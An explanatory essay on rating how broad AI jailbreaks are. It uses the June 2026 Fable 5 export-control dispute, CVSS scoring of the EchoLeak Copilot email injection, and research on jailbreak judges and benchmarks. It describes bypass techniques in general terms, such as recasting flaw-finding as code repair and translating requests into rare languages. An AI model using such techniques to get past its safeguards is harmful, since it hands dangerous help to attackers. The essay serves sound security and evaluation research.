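# Rating AI Safety Failures by How Many Users, Models and Contexts They Affect

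## What breadth means when a safety failure is rated

Companies that build large AI models try to stop them from giving certain kinds of help, such as working code for a cyberattack, but people regularly find ways around these limits. How serious each such failure is depends partly on its breadth, meaning how many tasks, models or people it affects. In June 2026 the US government and the developer Anthropic disagreed so sharply about one failure that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5, was offline for about two and a half weeks.

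### The Fable 5 dispute

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners who use it to defend their software, while Fable 5 went to the general public with much stronger protections against its use for hacking. Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got Fable 5 to produce information that those protections should have blocked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and at their urging he took it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*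 (2026).

On Friday 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act, citing national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter shortly after 5 p.m., and Anthropic then needed a government licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), some US organisations got Mythos 5 back after a government approval on 26 June, Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

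The most detailed outside description of what Amazon found comes from Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure who read the research paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers took open-source code with known flaws, and new code with flaws they had planted, and asked several models to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked it to fix the code instead. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that test the repairs, using a manual process of several steps. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same route to look for weaknesses. Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

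Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the night of the shutdown, called this "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The company defines a universal jailbreak as one that gets past a model's safeguards very broadly and opens up a wide range of hacking abilities, and no tester had found one. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued along the same lines in his calls with officials. Administration officials described a much larger problem. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the stronger model. A person familiar with the government's thinking complained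 to Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem "as isolated". In Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, a White House official said that the National Security Agency had seen Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

The two sides also disagreed about conduct, including whether Amodei had refused to fix the problem. But one side's "narrow" and "isolated" and the other's "full" are claims about breadth, and they cannot both be right. The public evidence favours Anthropic, though most of it came through Anthropic. The company chose Moussouris as a reader and ran the follow-up tests itself. It also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, examined Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.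 Jeffrey Kessler, the government's export-control chief, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the model's risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence. Lutnick's letter relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses but didn't explain which of those uses the models made possible, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

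The lifting of the export controls also did not settle whether the flaw had been serious. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to the risks "now presented" by the models. That wording is consistent with either a serious flaw that had since been fixed or a false alarm.

The two sides had no agreed measure to appeal to. Anthropic conceded on 30 June that developers had no common standard for which jailbreaks to fix first, and that governments had none for when to step in. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also described the severity as contested and proposed four axes for judging future cases. Meanwhile, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a five-level scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS).

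### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure a developer uses to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train models to refuse some requests, check who holds an account, and monitor use for signs of abuse. Many also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the request or the reply and block it if it looks harmful. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. An early and famous one, "Do Anything Now", was a block of text that users of the first ChatGPT could attach to almost any forbidden question to get an answer.

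A finding is one reported failure submitted for rating. A technique is the general method behind a jailbreak, which many different prompts can use. Amazon submitted a finding in which the technique was to present a search for flaws as a request for repairs.

Whether that counts as a jailbreak is disputed. Moussouris says it does not, because defenders find, fix and test every day and need a model for that work. Anthropic's answer depends on its classifiers, which it had tuned to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A prompt can therefore get past the classifier but stay within that margin, where little harm is possible. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, and classes every jailbreak reported for Fable 5 up to 30 June as minor. It divides more serious jailbreaks into narrow harmful ones, which unlock some specific dangerous behaviour,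 and universal ones. The company used the word "narrow" on 12 June but relied on "minor" by the end of the month. Because "narrow" refers to reach and "minor" to harm, evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

### Severity, breadth and likelihood

Severity is the overall seriousness of a finding, which a rating is meant to express. Breadth is one factor in severity and the damage a single success can do is another, and a finding can be high on one and low on the other. In the draft CJS scale that Anthropic published after the redeployment, a single output, such as an unknown and critical flaw in widely used software, can be enough to raise a rating even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable.

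A third factor, capability gain, is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with tools already available. Much of the June argument was about this gain, including Anthropic's objection that other models could find the same flaws. That objection would have held regardless of how many tasks the technique unlocked.

Likelihood is the chance that somebody will use the jailbreak to do harm within some period. Breadth raises it, because a technique that anyone can use and thousands already have is more likely to end in an attack. But likelihood also depends on whether anybody with the skill has a motive and whether the developer's monitoring would catch them, which counts of tasks or models don't measure. A jailbreak that works on every model on the market might never be used for harm if the researcher who found it keeps it private.

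### Six counts behind one word

People who call a failure "widespread" may mean any of six counts. The one at issue in June was universality, the number of different harmful tasks that one jailbreak unlocks on a given model. Definitions of universality differ. Anthropic's requires a jailbreak to unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. CNAS uses a scale that runs from a single prompt, through many prompts in one field, to many prompts across several fields, such as hacking and biological weapons. A jailbreak that unlocked every hacking task and nothing else would be universal by Anthropic's definition but would fall in the middle of CNAS's scale.

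Breadth also includes the range of wordings and settings in which a jailbreak works. Some jailbreaks depend on an exact string of text, while others survive any paraphrase. Some work in a single exchange but fail when the model carries out a long task on its own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, needed hours to build a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 and days to extend it to longer agentic work, according to CNAS. The range for Amazon's technique looked hard to define because the request was one that programmers routinely make, and Moussouris thought that no repair was possible without weakening the model for defenders. Anthropic did train a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the classifier also causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it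 doesn't show how well the classifier handles requests framed differently.

The number of models a jailbreak affects is hard to interpret without knowing what those models do when no jailbreak is used. If one jailbreak gets past the safeguards of ten models, an effect called transfer, the finding is broad and all ten need repair. But if nine of the ten give the same help without a jailbreak, the one that works on the tenth hardly matters. Anthropic's tests in June pointed to the second case. Three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and all eight other models it named, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration.

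The number of jailbreaks that work on a model measures how well that model resists attack. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the bug bounty programme 0DIN had 11 previously known jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 at launch, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. All 11 were older than Fable 5, so each must have carried over from some other model, but a rater could not work out from these totals how many users, models or contexts any one of them affects.

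The remaining counts are of people, starting with those able to use the jailbreak. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and gave that number as a reason not to recall the model over one narrow finding. An official could as easily have cited it as a reason for a recall, since every one of those people could have typed the prompt. The number is at best an upper bound on how many could use the jailbreak, because many of them could not have done anything with the reply.

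The people harmed are a different group from the users involved in the failure, and most of them may never have used the model. A single attacker with a working exploit for a bank's software can harm all of the bank's customers. Herrera and Nolan report that Bessent had taken charge of the administration's response to Mythos largely because of what such attacks could do to the financial system.

The last part of breadth is spread, meaning who already has the technique. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported in June that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never brought up Chinese access in their conversations. If the suspicion was right, it mattered more than the number of tasks, because a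 developer has less time to fix the problem than when the only person who knows the technique has reported it carefully.

The same failure can rate as broad or narrow depending on what raters count. Suppose a tester reports a one-line prompt that makes twelve models from five companies explain how to forge one particular kind of parking permit. The prompt works in any language and needs no skill, but it doesn't work for any other task. Even if raters count accurately, they will put this finding near the top of the scale if they count models or potential users, and at the bottom if they count tasks.

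### Who needs the rating

Developers need to know how broad a failure is to decide what to repair first. The range of tasks and wordings matters most to them, because it determines how much of the model's dangerous ability is exposed and whether a patch for one prompt will work against the next. Developers now largely set these priorities themselves. Gleave, who has tested models for many developers, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that they listen but dispute the severity of what he reports and set the repair timetable alone.

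Bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting failures, need a rating to set rewards. Anthropic opened one for Fable 5 when it brought the model back. A programme for a single model has most reason to pay for universality, because a jailbreak that unlocks many tasks is rarer and more dangerous if unreported. A programme that covers several companies' models should also pay more for jailbreaks that transfer between models, because one report then leads to several repairs.

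A government can leave the repair to the developer, press for identity checks, have the model withdrawn, or help likely targets strengthen their own systems. That choice depends most directly on how many people could use the technique, how many already have it, and how many would suffer. But withdrawal only works if attackers cannot get the same help elsewhere, and Moussouris pointed out that export controls do not reach foreign models or open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download and keep. An administration official told Axios that no other model had passed the bar Mythos set. That is a good reason for withdrawing Fable 5 if the jailbreak gave access to Mythos-level abilities. If it gave access only to the routine bug-finding that Moussouris describes, the order hindered attackers very little and took a useful tool away from defenders.

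## What software vulnerability scores count and what they leave out

Security teams have used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for about twenty years to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The two sides in the Fable 5 dispute had no shared scale like this for jailbreaks. CVSS goes back to a report by NIAC (2004), a council that advised the US government on infrastructure, and is now maintained by FIRST, a non-profit organisation for security response teams. It measures how hard a flaw is to exploit and how much damage one successful attack does, but not how many people or machines the flaw affects.

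### How CVSS 4.0 produces a score

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, defines eleven base metrics, and a rater picks one of a few fixed values for each. Five of them describe how easy the attack is:

- Attack Vector: how close the attacker must get, from anywhere on the internet to touching the device.
- Attack Complexity: whether the attacker must get around protections built to stop the attack.
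- Attack Requirements: whether success depends on circumstances outside the attacker's control, such as timing.
- Privileges Required: how much access the attacker needs beforehand.
- User Interaction: whether somebody else has to do something, such as open a file.

The other six describe impact. The rater judges the loss of confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can change it) and availability (whether the system still works), first for the system that contains the flaw and then for any other systems the attack reaches. Each loss is High, Low or None.

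Two further groups of metrics adjust the result. The threat group has a single metric, Exploit Maturity, which depends on whether attacks have occurred or working exploit code is public. If nobody fills it in, the formula assumes attacks are under way, so the metric can only lower a score. The customer sets the environmental metrics. A hospital can mark availability as vital for one of its systems, and a company with a server on an isolated network can lower the Attack Vector.

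These choices allow about 15 million combinations. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), the working group sorted them into 270 sets, asked experts which of two sets was worse, and ranked the sets with Elo, the method used to rate chess players. Five members of the group then marked where low, medium, high and critical should begin, and FIRST averaged their answers. Critical starts at 9.0. A CVSS score is therefore a ranking by expert opinion, and the combinations the experts compared did not include the number of users affected.

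Two CVSS metrics serve as rough proxies for the number of potential attackers. FIRST scores network attacks higher because it assumes more people can attempt them, and it treats public exploit code as serious partly because unskilled attackers can use it. CVSS has no proxy for the number of installations or victims. FIRST lists the "number of customers impacted" among the factors outside the scope of CVSS, along with financial losses and danger to life, and leaves customers to weigh these separately.

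FIRST leaves the number of installations out of the base score because that score measures severity, not risk. Severity here means what a flaw can do, in a reasonable worst case, to a system that has it. That stays constant over time and across customers, whereas the number of vulnerable installations rises with sales and falls as people install the patch. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) takes the same position in its *Vulnerability Metrics*. FIRST adds that filling in the threat and environmental metrics brings the score much closer to risk, but even then the score doesn't count affected machines.

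This makes sense for a company deciding what to patch, because it knows its own machines and has little use for a worldwide total. It is less helpful to a developer or a government, whose decisions affect everyone who uses the product. FIRST's "severity" is also narrower than the severity of an AI finding, which includes breadth.

### EchoLeak scored metric by metric

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal a company's confidential data by emailing an employee who used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that reads a worker's messages and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft repaired the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, on its own servers in May, disclosed it on 11 June and had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The attack is a theft of data through an AI product, not a jailbreak that extracts dangerous help, and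 data theft is the sort of harm CVSS was designed to score.

Microsoft scored the vulnerability CVE-2025-32711 at 9.3 under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the version 4.0 score as pending. Version 3.1 has three impact metrics, compared with six in version 4.0. It also has a metric called Scope, for damage that reaches beyond the component with the flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives the full record, which includes a second assessment, made by the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

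| Metric | What the rater judges | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Where the attacker can be | Network | Network |
| Attack Complexity | How much stands in the way | Low | Low |
| Privileges Required | Access needed beforehand | None | None |
| User Interaction | Whether a victim must help | None | None |
| Scope | Whether damage reaches other components | Changed | Unchanged |
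| Confidentiality | Loss of secrecy | High | High |
| Integrity | Unauthorised changes | Low | None |
| Availability | Loss of service | None | None |
| Base score | | 9.3 | 7.5 |

The attacker could send the email from anywhere and needed no account at the victim's company. The victim did not have to click on anything, although the theft happened only when they next asked Copilot a relevant question. The confidentiality impact is High because Copilot could read whatever the victim could read, and the availability impact is None because Copilot kept working.

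Version 3.1 combines the first four values into a subscore for ease of attack, which is 3.9 in both assessments. Microsoft's impact values give a subscore of 4.7. The formula adds the two subscores, multiplies the sum by 1.08 because Scope is Changed, and rounds up to 9.3. NVD's impact subscore is 3.6 and its Scope is Unchanged, so its score is the sum of the two subscores, 7.5.

The score does not depend on how many people use Copilot. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024, but if Microsoft had sold it only to one firm with ten employees, the attacker could still have sent the email from anywhere, the victim still would not have had to click, and the files would have been just as confidential. Every value in the table would be the same, and the score would still be 9.3, as it would with ten million users. Microsoft's and NVD's scores differ by 1.8 points, and fall on opposite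 sides of the line between high and critical, because the two organizations disagreed about what happens to a single victim.

Microsoft also filled in version 3.1's equivalent of the threat metrics, recording no known exploit code, an official fix and a confirmed report. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes another Copilot flaw with the same value for every metric, and these adjustments lower its score to 8.1. The same formula gives EchoLeak 8.1, regardless of the number of users.

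Attack Complexity would be harder to judge under CVSS 4.0. FIRST now reserves the High value, which lowers the score, for attacks that evade built-in protections. EchoLeak did this by getting past a filter that Microsoft had built to catch malicious messages. Every jailbreak also evades a safeguard, so the rule, read literally, would give the lower score even to a jailbreak that any user could copy and paste. But FIRST also tells raters to choose Low when an attack succeeds every time, so a rater could defend either value.

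### Two attempts to score breadth

Earlier versions of CVSS measured breadth with Target Distribution, the share of an organisation's systems that had the flaw. This metric was already in NIAC's report. In *Target Distribution*, CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines four bands: effectively 0%, 1 to 15%, 16 to 49%, and 50 to 100%. The cut-offs seem to have varied, since a user of version 2 who consulted its manual in 2011 put the lowest band at 0 to 25%.

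CVSS version 2 sorted the share of an organisation's systems that a flaw affected into bands, and multiplied the score by a weight for each band. A user posting to a security mailing list as fire0088 (2011), in *cvss questions*, complained about this metric. The user's client had a large and varied network, so any one flaw affected only a small part of it, and scores of 8 to 10 fell to between 1.5 and 2.5. Yet an intruder may need only one vulnerable server to get into a network, however many secure ones it has. The metric also depended as much on the size of the organisation as on the flaw, since one vulnerable machine is a third of a three-computer office but a negligible share of a bank's computers.

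FIRST dropped Target Distribution after version 2, and the network equipment maker Juniper labels it "CVSS v2 only" in its documentation. The environmental metrics that replaced it let customers change the base values but not enter a share of machines. The 2011 complaint and FIRST's later decision to leave customer numbers out of CVSS are indirect evidence of why it made the change. Target Distribution was a percentage within one organisation, so it would not have distinguished a Copilot with ten users from one with ten million. A firm where everyone used Copilot could have entered 100% in either case.

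Microsoft's DREAD came closer to counting people. It averages scores for the five components in its name: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) gives one attack on language models 8, 9, 8, 8 and 6 on these components, for an average of 7.8. Averaging limits how much the number of affected users can change the score, so a flaw with 0 for affected users and 10 on everything else would still score 8.

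Microsoft later stopped using DREAD, and the usual explanation is that raters too often gave the same flaw different scores. Critics also objected to rating discoverability, or how easily somebody could find the flaw, because a flaw rated lower for being hard to find is underrated once somebody finds it. For CVSS, FIRST instead tells raters to assume that the attacker knows everything about the flaw. The rating therefore doesn't depend on secrecy, but a flaw known only to the researcher who reported it gets the same base score as one that thousands of people know about.

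### Where security teams get the missing information

Security teams fill these gaps from other sources, starting with the list of affected products and versions in each flaw's public record. FIRST's user guide recommends that companies compare this list with an inventory of their own machines. This works badly for AI services. EchoLeak's record is tagged "exclusively hosted service" and has a dash instead of a version number. Microsoft ran the software on its own servers, so customers had no older or newer copies to count, and one repair in May 2025 fixed the flaw for all of them. Most leading AI models also run on their developers' servers. Open-weight models are closer to ordinary software, because old copies stay in use after the developer releases a better one.

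The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026 its estimate for EchoLeak was 7.2%, higher than for about 94% of scored flaws. STAR Labs' page gave an estimate of 0.5%, near the middle of the ranking, for the other Copilot flaw, which has the same CVSS vector and the same score of 9.3. The comparison is rough because the readings may come from different dates, but the fourteenfold gap shows that flaws with identical severity scores can have very different estimated chances of exploitation. EchoLeak's 7.2% is also hard to take literally, because Microsoft had fixed the flaw eighteen months earlier on the only servers that ran the product. Unless the fix failed, the figure could at most describe attempts.

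Some catalogues list software flaws that attackers have already exploited. The best known is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started in 2021. A flaw is either listed or not, so the catalogue does not show whether it had one victim or a million.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a few questions in a decision tree to lead the user to an action rather than a numerical score. CISA's guide has four possible decisions, the mildest of which is to track the flaw. The version for software suppliers, which Mansour Bahar and Wazan describe, ends in one of four levels of urgency for developing a patch, from "defer" to "immediate". Two of its questions together come close to measuring breadth. One is whether attackers can automate the whole attack across many targets. The other, called value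 density, is how much they gain from each success, which is little for a single person's email program and a great deal for a central mail server. CVSS 4.0 includes both as supplemental metrics, which FIRST specifies do not change the score. CISA judged that attackers could automate EchoLeak and that its technical impact was total, and recorded no exploitation.

On 10 June 2026, two days before the order on Fable 5, CISA made this approach binding on civilian federal agencies. Its *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases repair deadlines on whether the affected machine is exposed to the public internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue of exploited flaws, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. According to the security company Tenable, the sixteen possible combinations lead to five deadlines. The strictest applies to any catalogued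 flaw that gives total control, and it allows an agency three days to repair the flaw and check whether intruders have already got in. VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* lists the others as three days without that check, 14 days, 60 days and the next planned upgrade. Agencies must follow the timetable from 7 December 2026.

None of the four questions requires a count, and the deadline applies to each machine, so an agency with one exposed server has the same number of days as an agency with ten thousand. The answers can also be hard to obtain. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells such data, writes in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that CISA had published SSVC assessments for only 45.8% of catalogued flaws when the directive came out. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability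 Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the timetable "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch.

The provider of a hosted service has to make the repair. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, is introducing matching rules for providers from the same date, with a grace period until March 2027. Under these rules, providers must assume that an exploit can be automated unless they have evidence that it can't.

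### Software scales applied to attacks on language models

CVSS suited EchoLeak because the attack exposed victims' data. It suits a jailbreak less well because the person typing the prompt gets the text they wanted, the developer's data may stay secret and the model keeps running. A strict rater could enter None for every impact, which produces a score of 0, while another could count the bypassed safeguard as a loss of integrity and arrive at 7 or 8.

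Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested how well existing scales handle such cases. They collected 56 published attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, hidden instructions in a model's input, theft of the model and poisoning of its training data. They had three AI systems, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity, score each attack with CVSS, DREAD, SSVC and the OWASP Risk Rating. The OWASP rating multiplies likelihood by impact and includes a factor for the number of possible attackers. The researchers reviewed the AI systems' reasoning and averaged the results.

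The researchers then measured how much each factor varied within each type of attack. They used the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for the numerical scales, DREAD and OWASP, and entropy for CVSS and SSVC, whose values are categories. Entropy is zero when every attack gets the same value and grows as the values spread out. They found little variation, especially in scales with only a few fixed values, and concluded that language models need their own scales.

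For example, when sixteen jailbreaks were rated, all of them got Network for Attack Vector and None for Availability, so those two metrics did not distinguish between them. Under DREAD, the eight jailbreaks that need no access to a model's internals scored between 6.6 and 7.8, a coefficient of variation of about 6%. DREAD's affected-users component, which should reflect breadth most directly, was 6, 7 or 8 for all sixteen. "Do Anything Now", a prompt that ordinary ChatGPT users could paste in, got a 7, as did automated methods that come from research papers and take programming skill to run.

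CVSS totals varied more, from 5.4 to 8.5, but some of that spread is error. Four of the jailbreaks have identical CVSS vectors, which should produce identical scores, yet three score 7.5 and the fourth 7.1.

Using language models as raters is a larger weakness. GPT-4o scored discoverability by how well known an attack was among researchers, and Llama treated the attacker as the user when scoring CVSS's user interaction metric. The study's researchers corrected both errors. When GPT-4o gave two attacks identical OWASP scores, they asked for different ones and got them, so some of the variation they later measured came from their own request. Perplexity's ratings of how the same attacks affected confidentiality differed from one scale to the next.

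The researchers tested the method by having the three systems rate nine software flaws that already had official scores, and they describe the results as closely aligned. The CVSS values match in full for seven of the nine flaws, but the SSVC values match for only one. The flaws date from 2014 to 2019, so the systems may have seen their official CVSS scores in training.

Averaging three raters' scores and rounding the result also pulls scores towards the middle, which alone would reduce variation. Low variation is a fault only if the attacks differ in severity. The study has no independent measure of the harm each attack could do, so many of the 56 may have deserved similar scores. The narrow range of scores for affected users is harder to justify, because more people can paste a prompt than can run a research program.

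## Fixing what counts as one vulnerability and as a success

A CVSS score applies to a flaw that somebody has already identified and catalogued, but a person rating a jailbreak usually starts with a transcript. They have to decide which vulnerability the transcript is an example of and whether the attacker gained anything. Both decisions come before counting the affected users, models and contexts, and either can turn a narrow finding into a broad one.

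### A prompt, a technique or a weakness

Suppose a tester reports that a model refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Zulu. A rater could count the vulnerability as the single prompt, which covers one task in one language. It could also be the technique of translating requests into languages that are rare in training data, which covers any task and dozens of languages. Or it could be the weakness behind the technique: the developer's safety training covered fewer languages than the model can handle.

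*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, cites earlier work that traces jailbreaks to two general weaknesses. Sometimes a model's training to be helpful conflicts with its training to be safe, and sometimes safety training fails to carry over to inputs that the model can otherwise handle. The Zulu prompt and requests written in cipher both exploit the second weakness. A rater who looks only at the prompt will therefore record one task and one language, instead of a weakness that affects most tasks, many languages and probably other companies' models, and that several unrelated techniques can exploit.

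If each prompt is rated separately, anybody can check a rating by sending the same text again. But attackers can reword a prompt with almost no effort, and software can do it for them. Zhu and colleagues obtained 135 different prompt openings from a single run of one automated attack, so a bounty programme that paid by the prompt would owe 135 rewards for one discovery. The total of 11 jailbreaks that 0DIN held against Fable 5 also depends on what the programme counts as a separate jailbreak.

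A technique is closer than a single prompt to what attackers share with each other and to what a developer can train a classifier to catch. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, also separate a jailbreaking method from the altered prompts it produces. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, sorts attacks by how they manipulate the model and puts each instance in exactly one category. Raters still have to judge where one technique ends and another begins. Translating a request into Zulu and translating it into Hmong are surely the same technique, but a rater could count translation and ciphers either as two techniques or as one technique of disguising the request. Counting them as one would make the finding broader.

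The weakness matters most for a lasting repair, since a developer who blocks prompts in Zulu has not blocked them in Hmong. But nobody can observe a weakness directly, and one transcript usually fits several explanations. If raters used the two general weaknesses as their unit, they would also rate almost every jailbreak as equally broad. The technique is usually the best unit to rate, with the prompt attached as evidence and the suspected weakness noted separately.

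### One attack on many models, or many attacks on one model

To find out how many models a technique affects, a tester has to try it on many models. Most benchmarks are instead designed to compare models by trying many attacks on each. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe a draft benchmark of this kind from MLCommons. They gave 39 open-weight text models 1,200 prompts from twelve categories of harm, first unaltered and then rewritten with a range of known jailbreak tactics. The average share of safe answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07%. Every model did worse under attack, and 35 dropped at least one grade on a five-grade scale.

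Like 0DIN's totals of known jailbreaks, these figures do not measure how broadly any one attack works. If a benchmark runs ten attacks on ten models and each model resists all but one, every model scores 90%. The scores would be the same whether a different attack worked on each model or a single attack worked on all ten, so they cannot show whether the broadest attack affects one model or ten.

MLCommons found such uneven effects in a smaller trial with five models that accept images, where one tactic always produced unsafe answers from one model and never from another. Goel and colleagues write that AILuminate is "not a threat benchmark", and they did not publish the names of the tactics or models. They also give every tactic equal weight, so a model's score would improve if they added a few weak tactics.

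### Refusals, harmful answers and useful answers

The loosest test of success counts any answer that isn't a refusal. A stricter test requires harmful content, and the strictest requires content that is correct and usable. In Amazon's finding, every repair that Fable 5 agreed to make would count as a success under the loosest test. If success means code that exploits a flaw, Anthropic has acknowledged one case.

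The same attack can score very differently depending on how success is defined. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests. One of their tests counted an answer as a success if it contained no stock phrases of refusal. By that test, translating the requests into four rarely used languages, including Zulu, succeeded in 96.0% of cases and was the best of the eight attacks. When a language model instead judged whether the answers were specific and convincing, translation succeeded in 2.7% of cases and came last. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one model, and 31 merely translated the request back into English.

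Most testers now use a language model as the judge, and many ask it for a simple yes or no. Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *JADES* that such judges count answers as successes too readily. Their system breaks a harmful question into at most five weighted sub-questions, scores the answer to each from 0 to 1, and adds up the weighted scores. A total above 0.25 counts as at least a partial success. JADES matched the human labels on 98.5% of 400 answers, while none of the five older methods reached 89%. Three of the older methods gave credit for willingness to answer, and 15 to 17% of the successes they reported were false.

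Chu and colleagues then re-evaluated five well-known attacks. One attack's score fell from 93% to 69% on GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 90% to 49% on Llama 2. They also report that, in most cases, a quarter or less of the successes were full and the rest were partial. That share is probably too low, because JADES downgraded 48 of the 117 answers that their human labellers called fully successful. The labellers called another 138 of the 400 answers partly successful, which puts the full share at 46%.

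Yes-or-no judges can also miss real successes. *SceneJailEval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that several of them based their verdict on an opening refusal and overlooked the help that followed. On the paper's own test set, five judges built on language models missed between 20% and 53% of jailbreaks, while SceneJailEval missed 7%. The comparison favours SceneJailEval because the experts who labelled the set used its criteria.

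Those criteria change with the type of harm. Factual accuracy matters for instructions but not for hate speech, so SceneJailEval assigns each case to one of 14 scenarios before selecting which criteria to apply. Its harm score includes an estimate of how far the damage would reach, from one individual to a whole nation. A rater who combined this score with a separate count of potential victims would count part of the breadth twice.

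Automated judges both miss harmful answers and flag harmless ones, so a rater can't correct for their errors with a standard discount. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. Three general-purpose language models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers, while a classifier built for the job caught 97% but raised more false alarms than most of them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which draws on 6,642 human labels, finds that four judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. However, its labellers saw only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, so the sample left out obvious refusals, which are easy to classify.

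Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. If a is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = (share of real successes caught) × a + (share of failures wrongly flagged) × (1 − a).

In a trial on attack prompts, MLCommons' judge missed 17.1% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. In the benchmark, it flagged about 40% of the answers given under attack. With those error rates, it would flag that many even if only 19% were unsafe. On unaltered prompts it flagged just 20% of all answers, so its false alarm rate was presumably lower there. Some of the measured drop in safety under attack may therefore be due to the judge's errors. Goel and colleagues say the judge's accuracy would not be acceptable in a full release.

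The requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests and found that some were for things like tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

### The jailbreak tax

Few testers can check whether a model's instructions for a weapon would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, applied eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and compared the answers with those of the original model. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

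tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ original accuracy.

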